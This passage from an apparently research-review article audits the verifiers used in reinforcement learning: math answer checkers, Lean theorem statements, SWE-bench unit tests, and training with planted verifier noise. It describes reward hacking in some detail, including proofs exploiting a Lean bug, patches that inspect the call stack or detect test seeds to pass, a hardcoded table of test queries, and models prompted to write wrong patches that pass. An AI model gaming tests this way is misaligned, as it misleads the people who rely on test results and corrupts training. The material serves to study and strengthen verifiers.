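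Xin concludes that the main problem is tidying up strings, not parsing difficult mathematics. The error rates only partly support this. Whitespace and punctuation caused 93% of the LaTeX configuration's failures partly because they made up half of the rewrites. The configuration rejected 37.2% of the 15,704 whitespace and punctuation rewrites, and 37.5% of the 634 that involved sets. A model whose answers were mostly sets would have just as much trouble. Stripping full stops and line breaks is still a sensible place to start, because they are common and easy to remove.

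The cascade failed differently, by raising parsing errors on 12.7% of the rewrites. Its verdicts on the other 87.3% were all correct. Xin counts missing verdicts separately, which helps people repair the checker, but in training, an answer that the checker cannot parse usually scores zero anyway.

When Xin left out the synthetic answers, acceptance ranged from 57.5% to 88.3%, a spread of 31 points instead of 41. Xin writes that the order stayed the same, but the cascade moved slightly ahead of the string normaliser. The large gap between the two Math-Verify configurations remained.

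### Off by one above 10,000

For numbers, the cascade accepts an answer *a* to a reference *g* if they differ by at most one part in 10,000:

$$|a-g| \le 10^{-4}\,|g|.$$

An answer that is off by one therefore passes exactly when the reference is 10,000 or more. In Xin's test, the cascade rejected all 1,081 off-by-one answers where the reference was below 10,000 and accepted all 206 where it was not. The other three configurations rejected all 1,287. The cascade's overall false-acceptance rate of 16% is the share of large references in the sample, so a dataset with only small references would have shown no false acceptances.

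Suppose a task asks for half of 8!, which is 20,160. The cascade would accept any whole number from 20,158 to 20,162. A policy that often miscounts by one would be rewarded for the mistake on this task and penalised for it on a smaller version. To exploit the tolerance, the policy would have to get within 0.01% of the right answer, which is hard in most problems. Comparing whole numbers exactly prevents the checker from accepting these wrong answers.

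This finding came from rewrites that change the meaning of an answer. They can reveal false acceptances only for the kinds of wrong answer that the auditor thought to construct. Equivalent rewrites cannot reveal any, because they are all correct. Xin's rewrites are also short answers, whereas a policy writes whole responses, which might contain two contradictory answers or none. Ray's faulty checkers accepted wrong outputs of this kind.

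### Theorem statements that ask for the wrong thing

A proof checker needs no answer key, but the usefulness of its verdict depends on the formal statement it is given. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) examined five collections of such statements: miniF2F, ProofNet, FormalMATH, CombiBench and ProverBench. The problems range from school competitions to undergraduate mathematics. An earlier human audit of miniF2F, *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025), found informal problem statements that were incomplete, or impossible to prove because a hypothesis was missing.

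Many mistakes come from Lean's convention that arithmetic operations always return a value. Division by zero gives 0, and so does 2 − 3 in the natural numbers. A statement that uses such an operation carelessly can mean something its author did not intend. Ammanamanchi and colleagues wrote programs that look for these operations, try to prove from the hypotheses that each one is safe, and report those for which the proof attempt fails. Other programs search for a counterexample to the theorem or try to derive a contradiction from its hypotheses.

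The programs reported 4,833 findings. Ammanamanchi and colleagues class 398 of them as mechanically proven and the rest as warnings. They labelled 55 of the ProverBench warnings by hand and found that 42 pointed to a real problem. Half of the proven findings, 199, are axioms declared in ProverBench's files. The program for this category flags any declared axiom, so these findings show that a file assumes something without proof, but not that the assumption is false.

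Dividing the 4,833 findings by the 10,318 statements examined would not give a defect rate, because one statement can trigger several warnings and some statements were counted more than once. The audit covered 13 released versions of the five collections, including seven of miniF2F. Two of those seven contain the same statements split up differently, and each adds the same 74 findings to the total.

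A formal statement is *vacuous* if its hypotheses contradict each other, as happened with a problem in an early version of CombiBench. The problem concerns an infinite word of the letters *a* and *b* with minimal period *N*. The formal version required that no natural number smaller than *N* be a period. Lean's natural numbers include 0, and every sequence has period 0 because shifting it by zero places changes nothing. No word can therefore satisfy the hypotheses, and a model proved the statement in a few lines by deriving the contradiction and ignoring the rest of the problem. Requiring the smaller number to be positive fixes the statement.

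An early formal statement in CombiBench of a problem from the 1991 Asian Pacific Mathematics Olympiad was unprovable. The problem is to show that, given 997 points in a plane, the midpoints of all the pairs include at least 1,991 different points. The formal version did not require the given points to be distinct. If they all coincide, there is only one midpoint, so the statement is false.

In training, the policy would learn nothing from the unprovable statement, because every attempt at it scores zero. The vacuous statement would reward the policy for looking for contradictions in the hypotheses, a skill that would also earn reward on any other vacuous statement in the training set.

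Both kinds of fault distort benchmark scores. Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected 20 statements that had proven faults and were unprovable as released. Two models that had solved none of the originals then solved three and two of the corrected statements. By contrast, repairing ProofNet statements that were easier than the intended problems lowered the scores of the models they tested.

The audit also describes a fault in the software around the kernel. Before Lean 4.20.0, a command that searches for a usable lemma could leave a gap in a proof without warning. Combined with a second error, this gap made Lean skip the theorem and report no problem. At least three proofs claimed for DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a model trained to write Lean proofs, relied on this bug. Ammanamanchi and colleagues take this as evidence that models trained by reinforcement learning will find any loophole that increases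 their reward. The proofs are consistent with that claim but do not show whether training taught the model to use the bug.

Formal statements can contain mistakes even when people write them carefully. For *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics*, Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues (2026) wrote the main theorems of 50 recent research papers in Lean by hand and reviewed each one. They then had Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol look for errors, and the models found mistakes in the formal versions of 11 papers. For seven others, the published theorem itself was false as stated, usually because it omitted a trivial assumption. Browning and colleagues fixed all of these before release. By October 2026, participants had submitted accepted proofs of 40 of the 50 theorems. An accepted proof is strong evidence that a statement is provable, but not that it is the intended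 statement, since a vacuous statement is also provable.

### From fixed outputs to a policy in training

An error proved by one of these audits exists whichever model is being trained, but how often it occurs depends on the policy. The full-stop error, for example, might occur constantly with a policy that always ends with a full stop, but would never occur with one that puts its answer in a box with nothing after it. Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring both error rates on the policy's own outputs at the start and end of training.

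Xin nevertheless calls the audit's rejection rates a lower bound on the rate for real model outputs, which earlier work had put near 38%. The audit does not establish such a bound, because models do not produce the rewrites in the proportions Xin chose. The plain-expression configuration rejected 46% of the rewrites it is meant to handle, which is more than 38%. Reported figures for real responses also vary. According to Gupta and Joshi, Huang and colleagues found that rule-based checkers rejected 7% to 14% of correct mathematical answers on average, while the TinyV study found that 38.5% of rejected responses were correct. The TinyV figure is a share of rejected responses, so it is not comparable with Huang and colleagues' figures or Xin's.

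Training may also push the two kinds of error in opposite directions. If a policy sometimes writes an answer in a form that the checker accepts, the reward makes that form more common, so false rejections due to formatting should become rarer. Gupta and Joshi report that policies have learned to add a box to get past Math-Verify. A false acceptance that the policy can trigger becomes more common for the same reason. A fixed test set may therefore overstate false rejections and understate false acceptances. Gupta and Joshi consider the understatement plausible but note that nobody has measured it directly during reinforcement learning. In the closest evidence they cite, the share of wrong outputs rejected by a verifier that works without reference answers fell from 68% to 17% as the model writing the outputs became stronger.

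The findings about Lean statements should carry over to training more directly, because the fault is in the task and not in a particular set of outputs. A vacuous statement is vacuous for every policy, and a developer can remove it before training starts. However, a static audit cannot predict how soon a policy will find the contradiction.

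## Audits of unit tests in coding benchmarks and training sets

Xin could audit answer checkers by rewriting a correct answer, because the new form was sure to be correct too. It is harder to be sure that a rewritten program is still correct, especially when the task is to repair a large codebase. Most audits of unit tests therefore use differential testing, which compares a model's program with the reference solution on new inputs.

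### Early measurements on short programs

DeepMind's AlphaCode is a model that writes programs for programming competitions. Li, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode*, found that 30% to 60% of the programs that passed every test in existing datasets were wrong. They generated additional tests for their own dataset, CodeContests, and the share fell to 4%. These are shares of accepted programs, so they depend on how often the model was right as well as on the tests. The 4% excludes programs that were correct but too slow. Nearly half of the programs that CodeContests accepted would have failed the contests' own tests, mostly because they were too slow.

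*CodeContests+* (2025) reports that the tests in CodeContests generated by mutating existing inputs often accept incorrect programs and reject correct ones. A mutated input can break the problem's rules, for instance by exceeding a stated limit, and a correct program may then fail on it. Correct programs also fail when a problem has several valid answers and the checker accepts only one, so CodeContests+ includes custom checkers for such problems.

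HumanEval, a widely used set of 164 short Python tasks, had an average of 9.6 tests per task. One task is to return the common elements of two lists in sorted order. ChatGPT wrote a program that passed the tests even though it converted the sorted result to a set, which does not keep the order. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (Liu, Xia and colleagues, 2023) introduced EvalPlus, a tool for catching such errors. It uses ChatGPT to generate difficult inputs, then makes many small changes to them, such as adding one to an integer or repeating an element of a list. Preconditions added to each task remove inputs that the task does not allow, such as an empty list when the task is to find the largest number. EvalPlus then runs the reference solution and the model's program on each input and compares the results.

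The added tests raised the average to 764.1 per task. Across 26 models, the largest drop in pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts passes, ranged from 19.3% to 28.9%, depending on *k*. Two open models scored higher than ChatGPT on the expanded tests, though neither had on the original ones. A reduced version with only 16.1 tests per task was about as good at catching wrong programs, so most of the 764 tests were redundant.

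*CodeChat-Eval* (2026) still uses EvalPlus for HumanEval and MBPP, another set of short tasks. On MBPP, EvalPlus increases the average number of tests per task from 3 to 105. The expected values come from the reference solutions, and Liu and colleagues found that some of HumanEval's reference solutions were wrong, although *CodeChat-Eval* calls the resulting check "strictly grounded".

### How SWE-bench decides that a repair is correct

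SWE-bench, released in 2023, has 2,294 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. Each task starts from an issue, which is a bug report or a request that someone filed on GitHub, and from the pull request in which the project's developers resolved it. The pull request contains both the repair, known as the gold patch, and the developers' new tests. The model sees the issue and the code as it was before the repair, but not the tests, and has to write a patch of its own. SWE-bench then does the following:

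1. It applies the model's patch and the developers' changes to the test files.
2. It runs the tests that failed before the gold patch and passed after it. These check whether the patch resolves the issue.
3. It runs tests that passed both before and after the gold patch. These check whether the patch has broken anything else.
4. It reads the results from the log and accepts the patch only if every test in both sets passed.

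The developers wrote these tests to check one repair whose code they could also read, but SWE-bench uses them to judge any repair a model might write.

Step 3 also misses some failures because SWE-bench runs only the test files that the pull request changed. In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) ran the projects' other test files on accepted patches from three coding agents, and 7.8% of those patches failed. A developer can fix this gap by running the existing test files, without writing new tests.

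In 2024 OpenAI and SWE-bench's creators released SWE-bench Verified, a filtered subset of 500 tasks. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), 93 software developers screened 1,699 tasks, with three checking each one. They flagged 61.1% of the tasks for tests that might reject valid solutions. In one task from the machine-learning library scikit-learn, the issue reported that a function ignored one of its arguments. The tests required a warning whose exact wording scikit-learn's developers had agreed on during the pull request, which the model could not see. This is the same fault as the "list is empty" message in the largest-number suite.

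The screening was strict, since a serious complaint from any of the three reviewers removed a task. But it mainly covered false rejections. The reviewers rated whether the issue was clear and whether the tests excluded valid solutions. The only place to mention tests that were easy to game was a free-text field.

### Adding tests to SWE-bench

In *UTBoost*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) looked for false acceptances that this screening had missed. Their tool gives GPT-4o the issue, the existing tests and the codebase, and GPT-4o decides where to add new tests and writes them. If a model's patch and the gold patch give different results on a new test, the tool marks the task as suspicious, and two of the researchers decide whether the original tests were inadequate.

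One audit found 26 tasks in SWE-bench Verified whose tests were too weak. Coding agents had submitted 584 accepted patches for these tasks, and 92 (15.7%) failed the improved tests. The audit also found a fault in how SWE-bench reads test logs. SWE-bench uses text patterns to find test names, and when the entry for one Django test ran over two lines, it took the second line, "Regression for #9362", as the name. Errors of this kind affected the lists of required tests for 271 of the 500 tasks, and correcting them exposed another 79 wrongly accepted patches. Including similar findings in SWE-bench Lite, a 300-task subset of SWE-bench, the audit found 345 wrongly accepted patches.

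*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a later and more aggressive project also led by Boxi Yu, strengthens a test suite in two stages, using GPT-5 for most of the work. In the first stage, the model writes new tests for the issue and rewrites any that seem tied to details of the gold patch. It then adds tests for lines that no test has run and that affect or depend on the changed code. The second stage is a form of mutation analysis. The model alters the gold patch to produce plausible patches that pass the existing tests, and three model votes decide whether each is equivalent to the original. The model then writes a test to reject any non-equivalent patch that still passes the new tests, and loosens any test that rejects an equivalent one.

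The researchers ran the new tests on 11,041 accepted patches from the 30 highest-ranked agents on SWE-bench Verified. The tests rejected 2,184 patches (19.8%), including at least one in 251 of the 500 tasks. The leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, and it dropped to fifth place. The tests from the first stage alone rejected patches in 198 tasks, only eight more than before the model tried to improve coverage. Adding the mutants raised the number of tasks to 251, which fits the earlier evidence that coverage is a weak guide to what a suite can detect. The average drop in score was 16.5 percentage points on 150 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, a more difficult benchmark, compared with 14.6 on SWE-bench Verified, so the harder tasks did not have better original tests.

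Yu and colleagues describe all 2,184 rejected patches as incorrect, which is probably too strong. Their leading example is a Django issue about passing a PostgreSQL password through an environment variable. The gold patch converts the password to text first, but 25 accepted patches do not, so they fail the new test, which uses a non-text password. Such passwords do not appear in the paper's summary of the issue. One could call the missing conversion a bug, or say the test imposes a requirement that only readers of the gold patch would know about.

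### Why "different from the reference" is not yet "wrong"

A gold patch is at best one of many correct repairs. It may include improvements the issue did not request, and its behaviour in unusual cases may be accidental. Two correct patches can therefore differ in any behaviour the issue does not specify.

Wang and colleagues built PatchDiff, which has a language model write tests that pass with one of two patches and fail with the other. It found a difference in behaviour for 29.6% of the accepted patches. The researchers examined 77 of these patches by hand, using the issue, the repository and the new tests, and judged only 28.6% to be certainly incorrect. Counting every difference as an error would have given about 3.5 times as many errors as they confirmed.

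One of the clear errors comes from SymPy, an algebra library. With automatic evaluation switched off, creating an ordinary point raised an error about imaginary coordinates. The gold patch corrected the check for imaginary numbers. An agent's patch skipped that check whenever evaluation was off, which silenced the error without fixing its cause. Ordinary points then worked, but the library also accepted points with imaginary coordinates, which it is supposed to reject.

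### Attacking the tests on purpose

The audits so far started from patches that agents wrote to solve the task. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, also asked a model to write wrong patches that pass the tests. The paper's current version, dated November 2026, replaces several figures from the first version, published in June.

Rajan took the first 50 tasks of SWE-bench Verified and dropped one whose gold patch failed in the test setup. For each remaining task, Rajan gave Claude Sonnet 4 the issue, its tests and the first 30 lines of the gold patch, and the model proposed up to three patches intended to pass the tests without solving the issue. Rajan ran 127 patches, and 25 passed, covering 14 of the 49 tasks. The first version of the study did no further analysis and reported that 28.6% of tasks were "hackable".

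But a patch that passes may be correct even if its author meant it to be wrong. The later versions compare each passing patch with the gold patch in two steps. A text comparison first removes patches that differ from the gold patch only trivially, such as in spacing. Claude Opus 5.5 then writes a short program that calls the changed code on 6 to 12 inputs, and records whether the issue describes each input. Rajan runs this program twice with the gold patch, to discard inputs whose results vary between runs, and once with the suspected patch. In three of the 14 tasks, the supposed exploits were the gold patch itself, which left 11 tasks, or 22.4%.

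Rajan repeated the attack three times with the stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5, with and without the excerpt from the gold patch. The table gives shares of the 49 tasks, and the Sonnet 5.5 figures are averages over the three runs.

| Attacker | Accept a patch that behaves differently | Differ on a case the issue describes |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4 | 22.4% | 8.2% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 57.8% | 21.8% |
| Sonnet 5.5, gold patch hidden | 32.0% | 10.2% |

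Every row used the same tests, so each of these percentages depends on more than the tests. Sonnet 5.5 found 28, 29 and 28 such tasks in its three runs, so chance explains little of the gap between the two models. When the gold patch was hidden, 31% of the passing patches were copies of it. Sonnet 5.5 may have remembered the published fix, or the shortest patch that passes may be the correct one.

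Some of the exploits are blatant. One patch inspects the call stack and behaves differently inside the two tests it needs to pass. Another is meant to convert binary data to bytes but returns the word "memoryview", which is what the test expects. Others are hardly exploits. One issue was about how Django handled an empty list of fields. The gold patch changed the behaviour for any empty collection, while the attacker's patch changed it only for an empty list. Rajan read the passing patches from Sonnet 4 and judged that 8 of the 49 tasks (16.3%) had a clear hack, but nobody read the 179 differing patches from Sonnet 5.5.

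The 22.4% rate may also not hold for SWE-bench Verified as a whole, because all 49 tasks come from Astropy and Django, two of the benchmark's 12 projects. Even if the tasks were a random sample, 11 out of 49 would be compatible with a true rate of about 13% to 36%.

Rajan then checked whether agents on the public leaderboard do better on the hackable tasks. Across 134 submissions, they passed the 28 tasks from Sonnet 5.5's first run 28.6 percentage points more often than other tasks of similar difficulty. Most of this gap arises because an attacker can exploit a task only if it can get some patch to pass, and such tasks are easier for everyone. When the hackable tasks were compared only with other tasks the attacker could pass, the effect of weak tests was modest, and it was statistically significant only when Rajan combined all three runs.

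### Wrong repairs in training data

To measure how often tests wrongly accept ordinary outputs, Rajan examined 5,016 recorded runs that the SWE-smith project used to train a coding agent called SWE-agent-LM-32B. The share of tasks that a determined attacker can exploit is a poor guide to this rate. SWE-smith creates tasks by inserting bugs into working code, so the reference repair is to undo the bug. The project kept a run only if the resulting patch passed the task's tests. Although the agent learned by imitating these runs rather than by reinforcement learning, the tests still determined which runs it learned from.

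Rajan excluded patches identical to the reference, then tested one differing patch per task in 12 projects and got usable results for 873. Of these patches, 530 (60.7%) behaved differently from the reference on some input, and 169 (19.4%) did so on a case the issue describes. Claude Opus 5.5 then reviewed the 169 using written criteria. It judged 60 to be wrong repairs (6.9% of the 873 patches), 91 to be harmless differences such as ordering or formatting, and 18 to be unclear.

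Models made all of these final judgments, and no person labelled any of the cases. Claude Sonnet 5.5, which did not see the first review, agreed on 56 of the 60 and called another 32 wrong. The share is therefore 6.4% if both reviews must agree and 10.5% if either is enough. A third review, of 40 cases, agreed with each of the others about 90% of the time. However, the reviewers and the models that wrote the test inputs were all Claude models, so they may miss the same errors. The evidence is stronger for 55 of the 60, because Rajan obtained a new test for each that the reference passes and the wrong patch fails. These tests prove that the two behave differently, but not that the difference matters.

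Among the wrong repairs, one makes an exception for the exact data path in the test, another detects the test's random seeds and looks up the answers in a table, and a third removes a check that a login service uses a secure connection. In 15 of the harmless cases, the agent's patch followed the issue more closely than the reference patch, so the task was at fault.

Rajan ran similar checks on other collections. The table shows the results alongside the audits of agents' patches. The SWE-smith and R2E-Gym samples exclude patches identical to the reference, so the share among all accepted patches in those two collections is slightly lower than the table shows.

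| Accepted patches | Number tested | Counted as wrong | Basis for calling a patch wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, top 30 agents (SWE-ABS) | 11,041 | 19.8% | Failed a new test; people checked the tests |
| SWE-smith training data | 873 | 6.9% | Difference on a case in the issue, then model review |
| R2E-Gym training data | 485 | 5.4% | Same |
| Open-SWE-Traces training data | 384 | 2.3% | Same, with stricter review |
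| DeepSWE leaderboard, top 5 models | 1,344 | 0.9% | Same, with stricter review |

These percentages are not directly comparable across collections, because the definition of "wrong" becomes stricter further down the table. Rajan calls the last two figures lower bounds. On the DeepSWE leaderboard, 542 of the 1,344 patches differed from the reference on a stated requirement, and successive model reviews reduced these to 12. It seems reasonable to guess that several per cent of the accepted patches in this kind of training data are wrong, but nobody has yet confirmed this with human labels.

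A few per cent of wrong examples may be tolerable in a fixed set of recorded runs, but in reinforcement learning that share can grow if the policy learns a pattern that the tests accept. Two tasks in the Open-SWE-Traces sample are a particular concern. Their tests checked only unrelated changes from the same pull request, so a patch that ignored the issue could earn the full reward.

### Tests that reject correct repairs

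OpenAI's audits concentrated on the opposite error, tests that reject correct solutions. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports on 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and a second team checked every problem they raised. OpenAI concluded that at least 59.4% of the 138 tasks had tests with this flaw.

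In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests enforced implementation details that the issue did not mention. One task is to make pylint, a Python code checker, read type hints when it draws diagrams. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the original developers happened to create, so a correct patch without a function of that name fails before any test runs. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the task did not describe. For example, one SymPy pull request fixed three issues, and the tests cover all three, but the task describes only one. The remaining 5.1% had other problems.

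OpenAI audited only 138 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, choosing ones that a strong model often failed, where false rejections are most likely to turn up. The 59.4% therefore does not apply to the whole benchmark. It corresponds to 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the 500.

A model can still pass some of these tests if it has memorized the original code. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had classed as almost impossible. One required an `edit_only` parameter, which the issue does not clearly ask for. The model's reasoning included the detail that Django had introduced this parameter around version 4.1. As a reward, such a test would favour a policy that reproduces the published fix over one that derives an equally good fix independently.

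OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, then audited it too. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks were broken. An automated filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents that could run the code investigated each one, and a researcher who read their findings judged 200 to be broken (27.4% of the public tasks). A separate review, in which five engineers examined each of the 286 tasks, counted 249 as broken (34.1%). OpenAI withdrew its recommendation.

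Some tasks were broken because their tests were too strict or their prompts left out requirements or were misleading, and others because their tests were so weak that an incomplete repair could pass. The engineers named weak tests as the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks, while the agents did so in 4.1%. Models can still pass some broken tasks. The highest score on the benchmark had reached 80.3%, or about 587 tasks. If 200 tasks are broken and 531 are sound, the best model must have passed at least 56 broken ones.

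### Why repairing a test suite is hard

A test added to catch a false acceptance can also reject correct code. Rajan had Claude Sonnet 4 write such tests for tasks from the first audit, then ran each test on the gold patch (the reference repair). Of the 105 tests that gave a clear result, 65 (61.9%) rejected it. Used as a reward, each of those 65 would probably have rejected most other correct repairs too. Some had bugs such as a wrong import path, and others were based on a misunderstanding of the code. One required Django's `escape` function to decode special characters, although its purpose is to encode them.

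Another model judged whether each test would block the exploit it was written for, but it was often wrong. Of the 61 positive verdicts that Rajan could verify by running the tests, only 31 were right. In 14 cases the test failed on the gold patch, and in 16 it passed on both the gold patch and the exploit, so it blocked nothing. In the run without a check against the gold patch, the judge rated seven of eight hackable tasks as repaired, but running the tests confirmed only one repair.

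A new test should therefore count only if it meets two conditions when someone runs it:

- The reference solution passes the test.
- The wrong patch that prompted the test fails it.

A test that crashes or does not run meets neither condition. The scripts that apply the patches also need checking. One of Rajan's early scripts applied only the parts of a patch that fitted, dropped the rest without warning and ran the tests, so some results came from partially applied patches. Rajan later enforced these conditions and obtained tests for 290 of 324 wrong repairs in the SWE-smith data. For the other 34, no test met both conditions.

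A bad test can still meet both conditions. The earlier test for the message "list is empty" would meet them if the reference solution happened to use that wording and the wrong program did not, even though the test rejects the correct program that uses `max`. Such a test is *overfitted* to the reference, meaning that it checks for something the reference does but the task does not require.

SWE-ABS included a step to remove tests that depended on details of the gold patch, yet Yu and colleagues still found overfitted tests in 53 of the 500 tasks when they inspected the results by hand. They corrected these tests before calculating the main results. Excluding the 53 tasks instead would have lowered the share of patches rejected from 19.8% to 15.2%. Yu and colleagues report 53 out of 500 as a false-negative rate of 10.6%, but this is the share of tasks with a faulty new test, not the share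 of correct patches that the tests reject.

Detecting overfitting requires at least one correct solution that differs from the reference. SWE-ABS generates such solutions by altering the gold patch without changing its behaviour, but these variants keep the gold patch's choices wherever the issue leaves them open. Independently written repairs would be a better check, if someone has confirmed that they are correct. Limiting new tests to cases the issue describes also helps, because a difference from the reference there is more likely to be a real error. According to Rajan, the SWEPatchTest study found that only 9.21% of model-written test suites both accepted correct patches and rejected incorrect ones.

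Human effort does not guarantee a sound test suite either. The maintainers of SWE-Bench Pro spent 404 engineer-hours on a second version, repairing or removing 480 of the 731 tasks. Rajan then used Claude Sonnet 5.5 to attack 100 of the remaining tasks, with one attempt at each without seeing the tests and one after seeing them. On 23 tasks, the model produced a patch that passed the suite but failed an additional test that the reference solution passed. One of these patches was supposed to rewrite search queries but consisted of a table of the 16 queries in the tests.

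## Training experiments with errors planted in the verifier

An audit can find a verifier's errors but can't show what a policy would learn from them. To study that, researchers take a verifier they trust, add errors of a chosen kind, and train a policy on the faulty version. They also score the policy's outputs with the trusted verifier, without using those scores in training, and compare the reward the policy earns with how often it is right. A control run uses the trusted verifier as the reward. If the two runs differ only in the planted errors, and repeated runs agree, the errors caused the difference in results.

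These experiments require a task that a program can grade exactly, so most studies use arithmetic, school mathematics or short programs. A recent exception is a November 2026 study in which V trained a 4-billion-parameter model to explain the decisions of access-control software. The study used seven faulty verifiers, each degraded at a single stage.

### Flipping verdicts at random

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3 8B with GRPO on 374 Python problems from MBPP. Each problem has three unit tests, and the reward was the share of tests passed. Each time a problem came up, the model wrote 16 programs, and with a chosen probability the researchers swapped passes and failures in the test results for all 16. The table shows the average score on 90 held-out problems, using the real tests, at two fixed points late in training. The untrained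 model scored 0.487.

| Groups inverted | Runs | Score | Difference from clean training, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4 | 0.890 | |
| 10% | 6 | 0.884 | −0.6 (−3.0 to +1.8) |
| 20% | 4 | 0.884 | −0.6 (−2.9 to +1.8) |
| 30% | 4 | 0.870 | −2.0 (−4.2 to +0.2) |
| 40% | 4 | 0.806 | −8.4 (−13.1 to −3.8) |
| 50% | 4 | 0.355 | −53.5 (−107.3 to +0.3) |

The losses at noise rates up to 20% are small, but Plesner and colleagues warn that a nonsignificant difference does not establish equivalence. In the last row, for example, the average loss is 53.5 points, yet the interval just includes zero because the four runs varied so much. To show that 20% noise causes a loss of less than one point, the whole interval would have to lie within one point of zero, and none of these intervals does. The intervals also cover only the variation between training runs, not the uncertainty from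 using just 90 problems.

Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, found a similar tolerance for verifier errors in mathematics. They trained Qwen-2.5-7B with PPO and flipped the verdicts on all outputs for a random 40% of questions. Accuracy on the MATH-500 benchmark rose from 5% to a peak of 72.02%, compared with 75.85% without noise. When they flipped 50% of questions, training collapsed. Youden's J is 0.2 at 40% and 0 at 50%, so both results fit the theory that Rad, Filom and colleagues tested on Python problems in *Rate or Fate?*.

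However, much of the improvement did not depend on checking answers. In another run, Lv and colleagues rewarded stock phrases such as "First I need to" and ignored the answer. Accuracy still peaked at 70.21%, then declined as the outputs grew too long to finish. The run with 40% of questions flipped scored less than two points higher than this peak. Lv and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mostly brings out reasoning the model had already learned. Llama-3.1-8B, which reasons less well, tolerated noise poorly. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) supports this explanation, because further pretraining on mathematics made Llama respond to reinforcement learning more like Qwen.

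### Errors per output, per group and per question

Lv and colleagues flipped the rewards for whole questions because they expected that flipping them for individual outputs would slow training but hardly change the final result. Plesner and colleagues compared four ways of flipping 10% of test results, and their findings suggest the opposite. The table gives final scores, with the number of runs in brackets.

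| What flips together | Qwen3 8B | GLM4 9B |
|---|---|---|
| No flips | 0.884 (4) | 0.884 (3) |
| Every result in the group | 0.883 (6) | 0.895 (3) |
| One test's results for the whole group | 0.881 (2) | 0.869 (1) |
| All results for one program | 0.863 (2) | 0.835 (1) |
| Each result separately | 0.852 (2) | 0.864 (1) |

Part of the explanation is how GRPO compares outputs. Inverting a whole group changes each reward *r* to 1 − *r*, which reverses the sign of every advantage but leaves its size the same. If this happens with probability *p*, the average advantage is

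$$(1-p)A + p(-A) = (1-2p)A.$$

At 10% noise, the average learning signal keeps its direction and 80% of its strength. If all 16 outputs in a group are correct, every advantage is zero whether or not the group's rewards are inverted.

Independent flips can give equally correct outputs different rewards. In a group of 16 correct outputs, flipping each verdict with 10% probability causes at least one rejection 81% of the time. If exactly one output is rejected, it gets an advantage of −3.87. Groups in which every output is correct become more common as the policy improves. Plesner and colleagues caution that the algebra does not prove which kind of noise is worse for training, and several rows of the table come from only one or two runs.

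Whether whole-question flips do more harm than independent flips may also depend on the algorithm. PPO compares each output with a predicted score, while GRPO compares it with the rest of its group. Under PPO, inverting the rewards for a group of correct outputs pushes them all down together, whereas independent flips partly cancel out. Whole-question flips may therefore be more harmful than independent flips under PPO, which Lv and colleagues used, but less harmful under GRPO.

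Neither study tested errors that recur on the same question. Plesner and colleagues drew new flips each time a question appeared. Lv and colleagues reported 150 steps with a batch size of 128, which covers at most 19,200 of their 57,000 questions, so training did not need to repeat any.

A wrong answer key stays wrong each time the question is used. *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (2026) points out that training can reinforce the wrong answer only if the policy can produce it. If the policy never does, it learns nothing from the question under GRPO. If the key matches the policy's most common mistake, training reinforces that mistake on every pass.

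This may explain why some experiments with wrong keys did little damage. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025) altered answer keys at random, such as by adding or subtracting a number up to 10. Training still worked well when 60% of about 1,200 questions had wrong keys. When 90% were wrong, training did worse than it did on a single question with the right key. The model probably rarely gave many of the altered answers, so the main effect was to leave fewer useful questions. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) argues that real annotation errors depend on the question and are hard to predict. In its experiments, existing noise corrections gave no significant benefit with such errors.

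### Whether more compute closes the gap

If random errors only slow learning, enough extra training should make up for them. Mitsuhashi, Chen and colleagues tested this on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, in *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* (2026), a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICML. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters and flipped the verifier's verdicts at random, independently for each output. The rates of accepting wrong answers and rejecting correct ones each ranged from 0% to 50%. They measured compute by the number of outputs per question, which was 8, 16 or 32.

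Sampling more outputs per question improved accuracy at every noise level, but noisy training still fell short of clean training. According to the equation that Mitsuhashi and colleagues fitted to the 1.5-billion-parameter results, going from 8 to 32 outputs adds about 7 percentage points of accuracy. They conclude that compute cannot replace a good verifier. In an appendix, however, training with 64 outputs per question and 30% of verdicts flipped in both directions gave higher final accuracy than training with 4 outputs and a perfect verifier. Extra compute can therefore make up for noise, though here it took sixteen times as many outputs.

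The lasting gap does not refute the theory either. Mitsuhashi and colleagues made only one pass through the data in each run, although they report that the reward had levelled off by then. They also penalized the model for moving away from the reference model. Noise weakens the reward relative to this penalty, so the theory predicts a lasting gap.

Mitsuhashi and colleagues also conclude that false rejections do more harm than false acceptances. Their fitted equations support this only for the larger model. When half of the wrong answers pass, the larger model's predicted accuracy is about 2 points higher than when half of the correct answers fail, but the smaller model's is about 4 points lower. This agrees with the earlier formula J/σ, in which false rejections slow learning more than false acceptances do once over half of the outputs are correct. The larger model had passed that level,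 while the smaller one was at or below it in most settings.

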